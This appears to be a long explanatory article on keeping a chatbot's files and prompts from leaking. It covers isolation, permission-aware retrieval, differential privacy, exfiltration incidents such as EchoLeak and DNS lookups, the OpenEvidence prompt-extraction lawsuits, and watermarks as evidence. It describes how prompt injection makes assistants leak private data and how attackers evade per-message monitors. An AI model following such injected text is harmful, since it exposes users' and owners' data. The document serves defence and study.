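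These defences had performed much better in earlier tests. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2 per cent success rate. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that its detector missed almost no attacks. Proxy Barrier works on a similar principle to Data Sentinel, so its 98.8 per cent result also needs testing against attackers who know how the defence works.

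These tests measured whether attackers could get harmful answers or make a model do something its user had not asked for, not whether they could extract a builder's files. The attackers also had advantages that a learner would normally lack, including a lot of computing power and, for the detectors, the confidence score for each attempt. But people often didn't need these advantages. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the competitors together succeeded in every case, even with limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

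Defenders can argue that a layer is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if it can't stop a determined expert. Nasr and colleagues asked whether attackers could break each defence, not how hard that would be, and they agree that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. The 2024 SaTML contest also supports this argument, because its attackers eventually broke every defence but failed in most of their conversations. Nayan and colleagues argue that attackers who avoid a monitor by using several accounts or constantly rewording requests have to send more messages.

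Repeated failures also make an attacker easier to notice. In one of Nayan and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard flagged 35 per cent of LeakAgent's messages and 4 per cent of ordinary ones. At those rates, an attacker who sends 100 messages sets off about 35 alarms, and an honest user who sends the same number sets off about four. A platform that counts alarms by account can therefore use a classifier far too weak to rely on for any single message. Counting by account also reduces the problem of rare leaks, because the platform can ignore accounts with only a few alarms.

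The advantage disappears if the attacker finds wording that the classifier always misses, or needs only a few messages. A competitor who asks four ordinary questions about prices might set off one alarm or none, so the platform would have no reason to look at that account.

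## What does keeping data out of the model's reach guarantee?

Data isolation means keeping data where the model serving a given user cannot read it. If the tutor can't read the price sheet while answering, a competitor who asks it four ordinary questions about prices gets nothing from the sheet. Refusal instructions, training and filters all fail at rates that depend on how an attacker words a request. Isolation can guarantee that no wording extracts the data, but only if the model doesn't need that data to answer the user.

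### The guarantee and its limit

Suppose the competitor wants to know whether the price sheet gives large customers 30 per cent off or 10 per cent off, and starts with some odds in favour of 30. After seeing the tutor's answers, the competitor should revise those odds as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(answers | sheet says 30) / P(answers | sheet says 10)

If the tutor never reads the sheet, any set of answers is equally likely under both versions, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of any two versions, so the competitor learns nothing about the sheet from the answers, however many questions they ask.

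The "answers" in this formula have to include everything the user can observe, such as citations, error messages, response times and data sent to the browser. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that the rest of the store reveals. If the course book has an order form with prices at the back, the competitor can read the prices there.

The same reasoning shows what isolation cannot do. Give each answer a quality score from 0 to 1, and let u be the average score with a file and v the average without it. If u is higher than v, the answers cannot have the same distribution in both cases, because equal distributions have equal averages. Someone who starts with even odds and sees one answer can then do better than chance at guessing whether the chatbot had the file:

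best chance of guessing correctly ≥ 1/2 + (u − v)/2

In *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1 8B to diagnose invented diseases. It named the right disease 86.2 per cent of the time when it could search other patients' records, and never without them. An observer who knew the right name and guessed that the records were present only when that name appeared would be right 93.1 per cent of the time.

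A file that improves the answers therefore always gives away some information. Isolation can protect the price sheet from learners, because no learner should benefit from it, but it cannot hide the tutors' guide from them if the tutor consults the guide to find their mistakes.

The amount revealed can be small, though. An answer with k possible values reveals at most log₂ k bits, so "right" or "wrong" reveals at most one. The training company could therefore move the model answers into a separate checking program. The tutor would send the program a learner's entry and get back only "right" or "wrong" for each line. Learners could still work out a solution over several attempts, but the marking notes would never enter the context window.

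### Checking permission before the search

Permission-aware retrieval applies the guarantee to a store that several kinds of user share. Suppose the company marks 40 of its 400 passages as internal: the 20 from the price sheet and 20 from the feedback file that name a learner. Staff may read all 400 passages, and learners may read the other 360. When someone asks a question, the platform takes these steps:

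1. The login system establishes who is asking and passes that identity to the search program. The model has no part in this, so a learner who types "I am a tutor" is still a learner.
2. The search program looks up the person's groups and selects the passages that those groups may read.
3. It compares the question with those passages only.
4. It puts the five closest into the context window, and the model answers from them.
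5. The platform returns the answer, with citations and file details only from passages the person may read.

For a user u and a question q, this amounts to:

allowed(u) = all passages whose list of readers includes u

results = the five passages in allowed(u) most similar to q

If a learner asks what discount a firm with 50 employees gets, the best match in the store may be a row of the price sheet, but the program never compares the question with that row. The tutor might instead receive a course-book passage on how to record discounts. If the company replaced all 40 internal passages with blank pages, the tutor's answers to the learner would have the same distribution.

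A platform could instead search all 400 passages and remove the forbidden ones before the model reads them. The model still sees no internal text, but that text now affects the answers. If four of the five closest passages come from the price sheet, the tutor gets only one passage and gives a less detailed answer. A learner who asks about many subjects and notes which answers lack detail can work out roughly what the internal passages cover.

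Checking only the finished answer is weaker still. If the search returned passages at random, the chance that a question would bring at least one internal passage into the context window would be:

1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397 × 356/396) ≈ 0.41

If learners asked 1,000 questions, the model would have internal text in its context when answering about 410 of them, and an output filter that misses paraphrases would have to check each of those answers. The share would be far higher for questions about prices.

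| When the platform applies the rule | Passages searched for a learner | Internal text the model reads | What still depends on the internal passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 360 | None | Nothing, if the index, citations and timing also exclude them |
| Between the search and the model | 400 | None | How many passages remain, and how good the answer is |
| After the model has answered | 400 | Up to five passages per question | Anything the answer can carry past the filter |

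The condition about the index matters because search programs often use statistics from the whole store. Keyword search, for example, gives more weight to rare words. If it counts words in all 400 passages, the internal passages can slightly change the order of a learner's results. A separate index for each group removes this influence.

Many builders cannot label individual passages, but they can get a coarser version of the same protection by making two chatbots, one for staff with all four files and one for learners without the price sheet or the feedback. For workspace agents, OpenAI lets administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces control which connected tools and actions each group can access. Administrators can use this to block a group from a connected price database entirely. If different people should see different rows, the database has to check who is asking.

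### Separate stores, fewer fields and hidden keys

A company that serves several customers can give each one a separate store. Suppose the training company offers the tutor to 20 firms, and each firm uploads its own accounts for its staff to practise on. In a shared store, one wrong label or faulty query could show a firm's accounts to the other 19. With separate stores, the program that answers a firm's staff has credentials for that firm's store only, so the same mistake does not expose any other firm's data. The company then has to store and update 20 copies of the course book.

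The server also has to leave out data that the user's screen doesn't need. Otherwise, it can send whole files to the browser, as happened with the custom GPT messages. A safe design starts from an empty reply and adds only approved fields, such as the answer and the titles of permitted sources. If a programmer later adds a field for internal notes to the passage records, that field stays on the server until someone approves it. A design that removes a list of forbidden fields would send the new field by default.

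Passwords and access keys can stay out of the prompt. If the tutor needs to look up a learner's course bookings, the model writes a request, and an ordinary program checks it, adds the key, calls the booking service and returns the result. The model cannot reveal a key that never enters its context window, but a user may still be able to misuse the access the key provides. If the program looks up any learner the model names, a user can ask about someone else's bookings, so the program has to limit each lookup to the person who has logged in.

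### Limiting what one document can reveal

For documents that have to influence the answers, a technique called differential privacy can limit how much each document does so. Let D be a store and D′ the same store with one document added or removed. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers:

P(answer in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S | D′) + δ

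The number δ is a small allowance for failure, typically 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 in the experiments below. Leaving it aside, e^ε is the most by which an answer can multiply anyone's odds that a particular document is in the store. Suppose an employer thinks the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a certain employee's comment is in the feedback file:

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Employer's highest justified probability |
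|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

When ε and δ are both 0, no single document can affect the answers. The store as a whole can't either, because removing its documents one at a time would never change the answers. A useful chatbot therefore needs an ε above 0. If δ is 0, a single document can raise the average quality score by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 at an ε of 0.1 and 0.46 at an ε of 1.

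Researchers often use an ε of about 10, which allows a much larger change in the odds than the factor of 1,024 produced by the ten yes-or-no questions about a case report described earlier. Zhiyuan Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, surveyed five systems and found that three mainly used values near 10, with no justification from real deployments. At roughly that level, some of the methods start to beat a chatbot that has no documents.

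In one such method, from *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the search returned 30 to 50 documents, and the program gave each to a separate copy of the model. Each copy's proposal for the next word-piece counted as one vote. The program added random noise to the vote counts, then chose a popular word-piece. Changing one document changes at most one vote, which the noise can hide. To use less of the privacy budget, a better version held a private vote only when the copies' proposals seemed to differ from what the model would have written without documents.

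The small model OPT 1.3B answered 48 per cent of quiz questions correctly at an ε of 5, 57 per cent at 10 and 61 per cent at 40. However, Koga and colleagues included only questions with at least 20 relevant documents, because the method would probably fail on the rest. For example, a discount that appears in only one row of one price sheet gets one vote out of 30 and will usually be outvoted.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have the model write a full answer from each document. They release the most common words across these answers as keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the keywords alone. According to Zhang, this method starts to beat a chatbot without documents at an ε of about 2. It suits quiz questions, whose answers are mostly one to four word-pieces long, but explaining how to record a deposit takes more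 than a few keywords.

### Spending the budget over many questions

Each answer loses some privacy, and the simplest bound on the total loss is the sum of the limits for each answer, as with the leakage limits described earlier. At an ε of 10 per answer, 100 questions give a total of 1,000, and e^1,000 is too large to be a practical limit. More careful ways of adding up the losses help when ε is small, but Zhang calculates that they lower the total by almost nothing when ε is 5 or 10. Dividing a fixed total among the questions doesn't help much either. In tests by Mori and colleagues, a method that did this with a total ε of 20 failed completely once there were 20 questions.

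*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each document its own budget. A question draws only on the budgets of the documents relevant to it, and the program retires a document when its budget runs out. If each document can serve M questions, the total stays at M × ε however many questions people ask. With M set to 1 and a total of 10, the method was usually more accurate than the same models without documents on sets of 100 quiz questions. Simple addition needed a total above 1,000 for similar accuracy.

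In the main experiments, then, the program retired a document after one use. Zhang, who also worked on *Private-RAG*, shows what this means for a document that is relevant to a share p of the questions:

chance that it is still available for question t = (1 − p)^(t − 1)

If the document is relevant to one question in 100, it has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions. If it is relevant to one in four, it probably won't last three. The tutor's passage on deposits, which every class needs, would disappear almost at once. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as documents, which causes no further privacy loss because those answers are already public, but a learner with a different question about deposits would still get a worse answer.

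Wu and colleagues also tried a membership inference attack that used 30 questions about each medical conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored about 0.6 without protection and about 0.5 with it. This result covers only one attack on one collection, and Zhang cautions that it doesn't follow from the guarantee, since an ε of 10 would allow a score of 0.99995.

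The guarantee usually protects one document, but a person may have written several. For a patient with 20 records, a limit of 10 per document becomes a weaker limit of 200 for the patient. The guarantee also covers only the outputs that the researchers analysed. A chatbot that shows users the passages behind an answer breaks the guarantee, because under differential privacy an identifiable document may appear word for word with a probability of at most δ. Logs and response times need separate analysis.

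Another approach uses the privacy budget once, before anyone asks a question. Mori and colleagues group similar documents and have a model write synthetic replacements, with a limit on each document's influence. The chatbot then searches only the replacements, so the total ε stays the same for any number of questions. The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama-3.1 8B. The per-answer method used an ε of 10 for each question, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in total.

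| Task | No documents | Ordinary RAG | Noise in each answer, ε = 10 per question | Synthetic documents, ε = 10 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing invented diseases | 0.0% | 86.2% | 48.9% | 61.3% |
| Recommending films | 43.6% | 70.8% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| Answering quiz questions | 88.2% | 95.1% | 84.9% | 91.2% |

When asked in 100 messages who had a certain disease, ordinary RAG revealed patients' full names 81 to 90 times, depending on the model. Synthetic documents cut this to about once. But for diseases that appeared in 30 records or fewer, answers based on synthetic documents from another small model, Phi-4-mini, were right less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for diseases in more than 150 records. Mori and colleagues consider this inaccuracy unavoidable, since a system that could answer reliably about a rare disease would reveal that someone in the records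 has it.

The training company could use differential privacy to tell tutors what learners commonly find hard, although 50 feedback passages may be too few for it to work well. It would not work for the model answers or the prices, because each appears in only one place and has to be exact.

### How isolation breaks in practice

All these guarantees assume that the software enforces the rules correctly. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes a serious flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used program that passes requests from applications to AI models and tools. When one of its identity checks failed, LiteLLM returned an identity with no restrictions instead of rejecting the request. Wiz saw attackers use the flaw against decoy servers it had set up. If the tutor's search program had such a flaw, a stranger with an invalid login could search all 400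 passages. Permission checks therefore need to refuse by default, and the company should test them with invalid and expired logins as well as valid ones.

Data can also reach someone else even when permissions work as intended. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's e-mails and documents. An attacker could send someone an e-mail containing text addressed to the assistant. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, its search could retrieve that e-mail. The text could then make Copilot put private data into a web address, which the recipient's browser contacted without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

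Copilot had read only what its user was allowed to read, so filtering passages by permission would not have stopped the attack. The bookkeeping tutor has the same weakness when staff use it, because they can search the price sheet together with feedback written by outsiders. The company can stop the chat page from loading outside addresses automatically, require approval before the tutor sends anything to another service, or keep outsiders' text out of any session with access to the price sheet.

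A code sandbox also has to block less obvious ways for data to leave. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reports that Check Point, a security company, found a flaw in ChatGPT that let attackers take data out through name lookups. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS). The request can reach a server run by the owner of the name, so a program can send data out by putting it in the name, without opening a normal connection. A name can have up to about 250 characters, so a few hundred lookups could carry the tutor's entire price sheet. The ChatGPT attack used prompt injection to start the transfer, and the user saw no sign of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026.

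An intruder who steals only the embeddings may still recover text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, compute the embedding of the guess, and revise the guess until the two embeddings matched. It recovered 92 per cent of texts of 32 word-pieces exactly. The tutor's passages have about 400 word-pieces each and would be harder to recover word for word, but a partial copy might still include names and prices. The attacker had to be able to query the embedding model, but in 2025 researchers including Morris translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one and inferred sensitive facts about the texts from the result. The embeddings of the 40 internal passages therefore need the same access rules as the passages.

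Shared caches can reveal information through response times. Many providers save a model's work on the beginning of a prompt so that the next request with the same beginning gets a faster reply. If users share the cache, a fast reply suggests that someone else has recently sent the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. An attacker can only confirm guesses this way, so the leak mainly threatens short secrets in otherwise predictable prompts. Providers can prevent it by keeping a separate cache for each customer.

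The company that runs the model can also lose the data. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that HD Moore and his team at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million test prompts to AI providers between July and November 2026. The prompts contained decoy passwords, access keys and web links that no legitimate system would use. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the team sent each decoy only once, to one provider, so any later use showed which request had leaked.

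The test found signs of break-ins at at least three hosting providers. Attackers stole hundreds of decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours and used them in tens of thousands of requests. Companies that resell access to models could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the hidden links in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention".

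If someone uses the decoy key, that is strong evidence of theft. An opened link is weaker evidence, because an automatic scanner could have opened it without anyone reading the prompt, but it still shows that the text went further than the customer had agreed to. The test can also miss leaks, because a thief may copy the prompt without using the key or opening the link.

Many of the prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers through one account. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 of its connections. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the three, but IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* ("OpenRouter removes three providers after prompts and keys leak") names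 Together AI, Phala and Novita.

Those three companies have disclosed incidents. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* ("OpenRouter expels three AI providers for leaking prompts and keys"), an AI programming agent at Together AI exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts. An attacker broke into a server at Phala. Novita mistakenly sent some requests to another company for more than five months.

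Moore recommends running models on one's own machines where possible, or otherwise dealing directly with a major provider. A company can also plant its own decoys and remove anything that looks like a key before a prompt leaves its systems, but this filter would miss a price list or a learner's comment. Permission-aware retrieval helps more with these because it reduces what the provider receives. A learner's question would send the provider the system prompt and five of the 360 permitted passages, but none of the 40 internal ones. A question from staff could still send any of the 400.

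## What recourse is left once the content is out?

Suppose a rival bookkeeping school opens a chatbot that quotes the training company's discounts and assigns exercises from the company's course book. Isolation could have protected the price sheet, but it can't undo a leak. The company can sue or ask the firm hosting the rival's chatbot to remove the copied text. Either way, it will need proof. It may also have duties to the publisher of a book it uploaded or to the learners named in its feedback file.

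### A lawsuit over a system prompt

On 26 February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trade Secrets 2026*, a Chambers guide for lawyers, calls it perhaps the most closely watched trade secret suit in the state that year. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law it was "exactly the kind of case I was expecting."

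According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Pathway's chief medical officer registered in September 2024 with the identification number of a real medical professional in Florida. This gave him unlimited questions, while the general public gets two a week. On 9 November he allegedly sent dozens of messages meant to extract the system prompt, many of them disguised as questions about drugs. In December, OpenEvidence told Pathway to stop. It says it spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts.

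Pathway Medical asked the judge to dismiss the case in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The company described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It argued that its officer had registered in his own name and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a doctor to try Pathway's product.

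OpenEvidence had records of the conversations, so it could quote eight of the messages. It left out the replies, which would have shown whether anything leaked in that chat. If the bookkeeping tutor were a custom GPT, the training company would have had no messages to quote, because builders cannot view users' conversations.

### What each claim requires

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also show that someone acquired, disclosed or used it improperly.

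Pathway objected that OpenEvidence had never told the court what its prompt contained, even in a sealed filing, so nobody could tell which parts were secret. The training company could answer that objection more easily by pointing to the rows of its price sheet. Pathway also objected that OpenEvidence had described only an attempted theft. The complaint alleged that Pathway had obtained at least some of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a party suspects but cannot yet show. It would be hard to win damages for a failed attempt, but the Act also lets a court forbid a threatened theft.

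The Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means, but not reverse engineering. A competitor who infers the tutoring rules from ordinary answers therefore has a good defence, at least if no contract forbids it. The defence is much weaker if the competitor used a tutor's identity to get the rules.

OpenEvidence also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It applies to anyone who obtains information by using a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access they have. Most civil claims also require a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Pathway replied that the Act doesn't cover a website open to the public, that breaking the terms of use isn't enough, and that the cost of blocking a competitor is not the right kind of loss. The last point is debatable, because the Act's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an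 offence, but the Supreme Court said in 2021 that the definition focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A learner who has paid for the tutor and only types questions would be harder to sue than Pathway, whose officer had allegedly used someone else's number to get in.

A claim for breach of the terms of use requires an agreement, a breach and some harm. Pathway argued that there was no agreement, because people could use the chatbot without clicking to accept its terms. OpenEvidence said that anyone who registered had accepted them. The training company can avoid this dispute on its own website by making learners tick a box to accept terms that forbid extraction. A learner using a custom GPT has an agreement with OpenAI, not with the company, so the company would need a separate one.

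Harm can be difficult to show even with a signed contract. Chatham Financial, which runs a platform for managing property loans, sued a former customer in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware for allegedly helping a competitor. Their contract barred the customer from using the platform to build a competing product. But the judge at first dismissed parts of the case, partly because Chatham had not described any damage that counts under contract law or the hacking law (Bibas, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion*). Chatham then rewrote and refiled both claims.

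Copyright covers the wording of the course book, but not the methods it teaches or the bare prices on the sheet. The owner of an American work must normally register it before suing. OpenEvidence relied on a separate rule in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. In response, Pathway cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office found that this rule did not stop researchers from testing AI safeguards with adversarial messages.

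A later ruling supports the same conclusion. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports that a New York judge held that crawling a website despite its robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away, does not break the DMCA's rule. A refusal instruction does more than robots.txt because the model usually follows it, but it is also a request in words, so a court might well treat it the same way.

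The DMCA also offers a cheaper remedy for the course book, though not for the prices. If the rival's chatbot contains the book, the training company can send a takedown notice to the platform hosting the chatbot. An American platform that ignores a valid notice risks losing its legal protection against claims over what its users upload.

### How the OpenEvidence cases ended

Doximity, a larger medical technology company, bought Pathway before the dispute reached a judgment, announcing the deal in August 2025. OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity in June. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Says Competitor Hacked Prompts to Steal Secrets* describes similar allegations, including a scheme to expose the chatbot's knowledge base. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* records Doximity's reply that OpenEvidence was using the courts to stifle fair competition.

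In October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit but kept the right to refile it. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in another suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

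It took another year for the remaining parties, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway, to tell the judge, on 15 October 2026, that they had agreed in principle to settle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) confirmed the settlement five days later. None of the three suits therefore produced a final judgment on whether taking a system prompt by prompt injection is trade secret theft.

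Another court, in Connecticut, penalised a prompt injection in August 2026, though the attack was not meant to extract anything. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe the decision as apparently the first in the United States to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court.

### Is a refusal instruction a reasonable measure?

A builder can argue that trade secret law requires only reasonable precautions, and that a secret doesn't stop being a secret just because someone got round them. A refusal is also notice that the builder considers the text private, so someone who rewords the request after ten refusals can hardly claim to have found the answer by accident.

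Besides refusals, OpenEvidence said it used encryption, trained the model to resist prompt injection, and prohibited prompt injection in its terms of use. It also had confidentiality agreements with its staff, and only the few employees who worked on the system prompt could see it.

A defendant can reply that the builder put the secret in a chatbot designed to answer strangers. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* points out that an attacker can exploit this purpose. OWASP and Anthropic warn developers that prompts leak, and OpenAI told builders that users could download files when the code option was on. A court might ask why the training company, after such warnings, left its price sheet in a chatbot that didn't need it. If the tutor gives the prices to any learner who asks, the defendant can also argue that they were readily available by proper means.

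A refusal instruction is therefore probably useful evidence alongside other measures, but not enough on its own. Its value is likely to fall as its failures become better known, so a court might judge a builder in 2026 more strictly than one in November 2023. Courts usually expect more effort to protect more valuable secrets, so the same instruction might be enough for the tutoring rules but not for the price sheet.

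### When the builder is the one exposed

Suing over a leaked file also draws attention to how the builder got it. Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 PDFs they had downloaded through the gap in the code sandbox's permissions. They judged 163 (28.8 per cent) infringing and 365 legitimate, and labelled the other 38 unknown. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training materials for certification exams that cost over $2,000.

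Two of the researchers independently labelled every file, agreed on 94.7 per cent, and settled the rest by discussion. They counted a file as infringing if it contained an explicit notice forbidding reproduction. Lecture slides, research papers and files under certain Creative Commons licences counted as legitimate. They labelled files with a copyright symbol but no such notice as unknown.

Shen and colleagues present their figure as an approximate lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. A notice shows only that someone claims the copyright; the uploader may have had permission. If the training company's own course book opens with the standard notice, this rule would label the company's copy as infringing. But publishers own the copyright in many research papers, so some of the 365 "legitimate" files may have been uploaded without permission.

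Leaked personal data creates a duty even if nobody sues. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the training company if it is based in the EU or sells courses to people there. Under the GDPR, a security failure that discloses personal data to the wrong person is a breach, whether an attack or an accident caused it.

Because the company decided to use the feedback in this way, it must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It can omit the report only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and even then it must keep its own record of the breach. The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, and give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. If the risk to those people is high, the company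 generally has to tell them too. A platform that handles the data on the company's behalf must tell the company about any breach without undue delay.

If a learner writes at 5 p.m. on a Friday that the tutor has shown her another learner's comment, the company has until 5 p.m. on Monday to make any required report. A comment about getting deposits wrong may pose little risk, but one that mentions the other learner's illness could be serious. If the tutor is a custom GPT, the company may be unable to find out how many other people saw the comment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so a builder should check which rule is in force.

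### Proving that another chatbot uses the files

OpenEvidence could not show that Pathway had obtained its prompt. The training company can prepare evidence in advance by planting something in its files that nobody else would write. To serve as evidence, the planted material has to show up in the answers of someone else's chatbot, unlike the marker strings that an output filter looks for.

The simplest plant is an invented detail. The company could add five fictional businesses to its exercises and choose each one's opening balance at random from ten plausible sums. If the rival's chatbot gives all five balances correctly, the probability that it guessed them is:

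(1/10)^5 = 1 in 100,000

Rewording doesn't remove this evidence as long as the balances stay the same. But a competitor who reads the files carefully may delete the invented businesses. The invented details also have to be harmless to learners, so a fictional bakery is better than a false tax rule.

A statistical watermark spreads the evidence through the text. A language model rewrites the files, and at each step a secret key sorts the possible next word-pieces into a green list and a red list. The model chooses green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would, which readers are unlikely to notice. The company later asks the suspect chatbot about the same subjects and counts the green word-pieces, G, among all T word-pieces in the answers. If γ is the share of green word-pieces expected by chance, the test is:

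z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ at one half, about 200 of 400 word-pieces should be green by chance. If the company finds 240, z is 4, and chance would produce a result that high roughly once in 30,000 tests.

*Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of test to chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation, and reports that it was more accurate than the alternatives and needed fewer questions. *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding invented, watermarked documents and leaving the owner's documents unchanged. It reports that relatively few questions were enough to detect the invented documents.

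Paraphrasing weakens a watermark because the replacement words are green only about as often as chance predicts. If rewording cuts the green share from 60 to 52.5 per cent, 400 word-pieces contain 210 green ones and z falls to 1, a score that unwatermarked text would reach by chance about one time in six. The company would then need 6,400 word-pieces, 16 times as much text, to get back to a z of 4.

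*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) reports that a watermark was still detectable after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text. Detection took about 800 word-pieces on average, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Much more capable models have come out since, and a competitor could use one to reword the whole collection before uploading it.

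A positive test also doesn't show how the rival got the text. The rival may have bought the course book rather than extracted the text from the tutor. To tell which, the company can plant one set of details in the book it sells and another in the copy it uploads. If the rival's chatbot repeats details found only in the uploaded copy, the text probably came from the tutor.
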